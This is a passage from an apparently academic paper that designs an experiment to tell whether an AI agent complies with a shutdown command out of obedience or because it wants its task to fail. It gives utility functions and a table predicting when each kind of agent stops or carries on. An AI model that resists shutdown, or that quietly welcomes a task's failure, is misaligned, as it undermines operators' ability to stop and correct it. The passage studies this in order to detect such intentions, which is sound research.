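A similar experiment could show whether an agent that accepts shutdown intends its task to fail. The experimenter would tell the agent moving files that the job will fail whatever it does, for example because someone will wipe the new server at midnight, and then tell it to stop. An agent that wants to avoid disobeying would still have a reason to stop, but one that would have stopped only to keep the job from being completed would not. The second agent might stop anyway if it is indifferent between stopping and continuing.

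As before, a small penalty for stopping breaks this tie. Suppose the agent must file a short report before it shuts down, which reduces its utility by 0.1. If failure is guaranteed, the agent with U = −10T then carries on.

This would not catch the agent that is glad to fail but also minds defying the operator, because that agent would still stop to avoid doing so. Catching it requires a second change, in which the operator says that the agent is free to continue, so that carrying on no longer counts as defiance. The table shows what each agent would do with neither change, with one, and with both, and gives the utility of carrying on in brackets.

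| Agent | Utility of complying | Neither | Failure guaranteed | Free to continue | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values the task, minds defiance: 10T − 100V | −0.1 | Stops (−90) | Stops (−100) | Carries on (10) | Carries on (0) |
| Minds only defiance: −100V | −0.1 | Stops (−100) | Stops (−100) | Carries on (0) | Carries on (0) |
| Believes that finishing is harmful: −10T | −0.1 | Stops (−10) | Carries on (0) | Stops (−10) | Carries on (0) |
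| Glad of failure, minds defiance: (1 − T) − 100V | 0.9 | Stops (−100) | Stops (−99) | Stops (0) | Carries on (1) |

The first two agents do not intend the failure and behave alike. An experimenter could distinguish them by offering the second program, because only the agent that values its task would give something up to start it. The other two agents intend the failure, and each has its own pattern of behavior. When both changes apply, every agent should carry on. If an agent stops even then, it probably has another reason, such as the effort of continuing, and the other results are weak evidence of its intentions.

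The penalty for stopping has to be small. If it rises to 2, the agent that is glad of failure carries on as long as it is permitted to, and its pattern of behaviour matches that of the first two agents. This agrees with the definitions, under which the failure no longer counts as intended at that penalty.

An agent that values its task at 10 but follows a rule against defiance would also match the first two, if permission lifted the rule, so the experiment cannot show whether an agent is avoiding a penalty or following a rule. Under Definition 13, the rule-following agent stops in order to avoid defiance, but under Definition 4.4 it intends nothing if carrying on is in the reference set. Theorem 14 does not rule out this disagreement, because an agent that obeys a rule when its own utilities favor doing otherwise is not robustly optimal.

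The order and wording of the messages also matter. If the operator gave the command before announcing that the server would be wiped, an obedient agent might conclude that the command no longer mattered. Giving it afterwards makes clear that the operator still wants the agent to stop. If the operator permits the agent to continue, an agent that had inferred a security flaw from the command might now infer that there is no flaw. The operator should therefore explain that the flaw is still there but that the agent may choose whether to continue.

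With a language model, the experimenter would have to run each version many times and compare how often the model carries on. A neutral notice, such as one about wiping an unrelated server, would show how much of the change comes from adding any notice at all. The experimenter should also check that the model avoids filing the report when nothing else is at stake, because its utilities are unknown and may not penalize filing. The model also has to believe that the job will fail, so letting it inspect the schedule for wiping the server would help.
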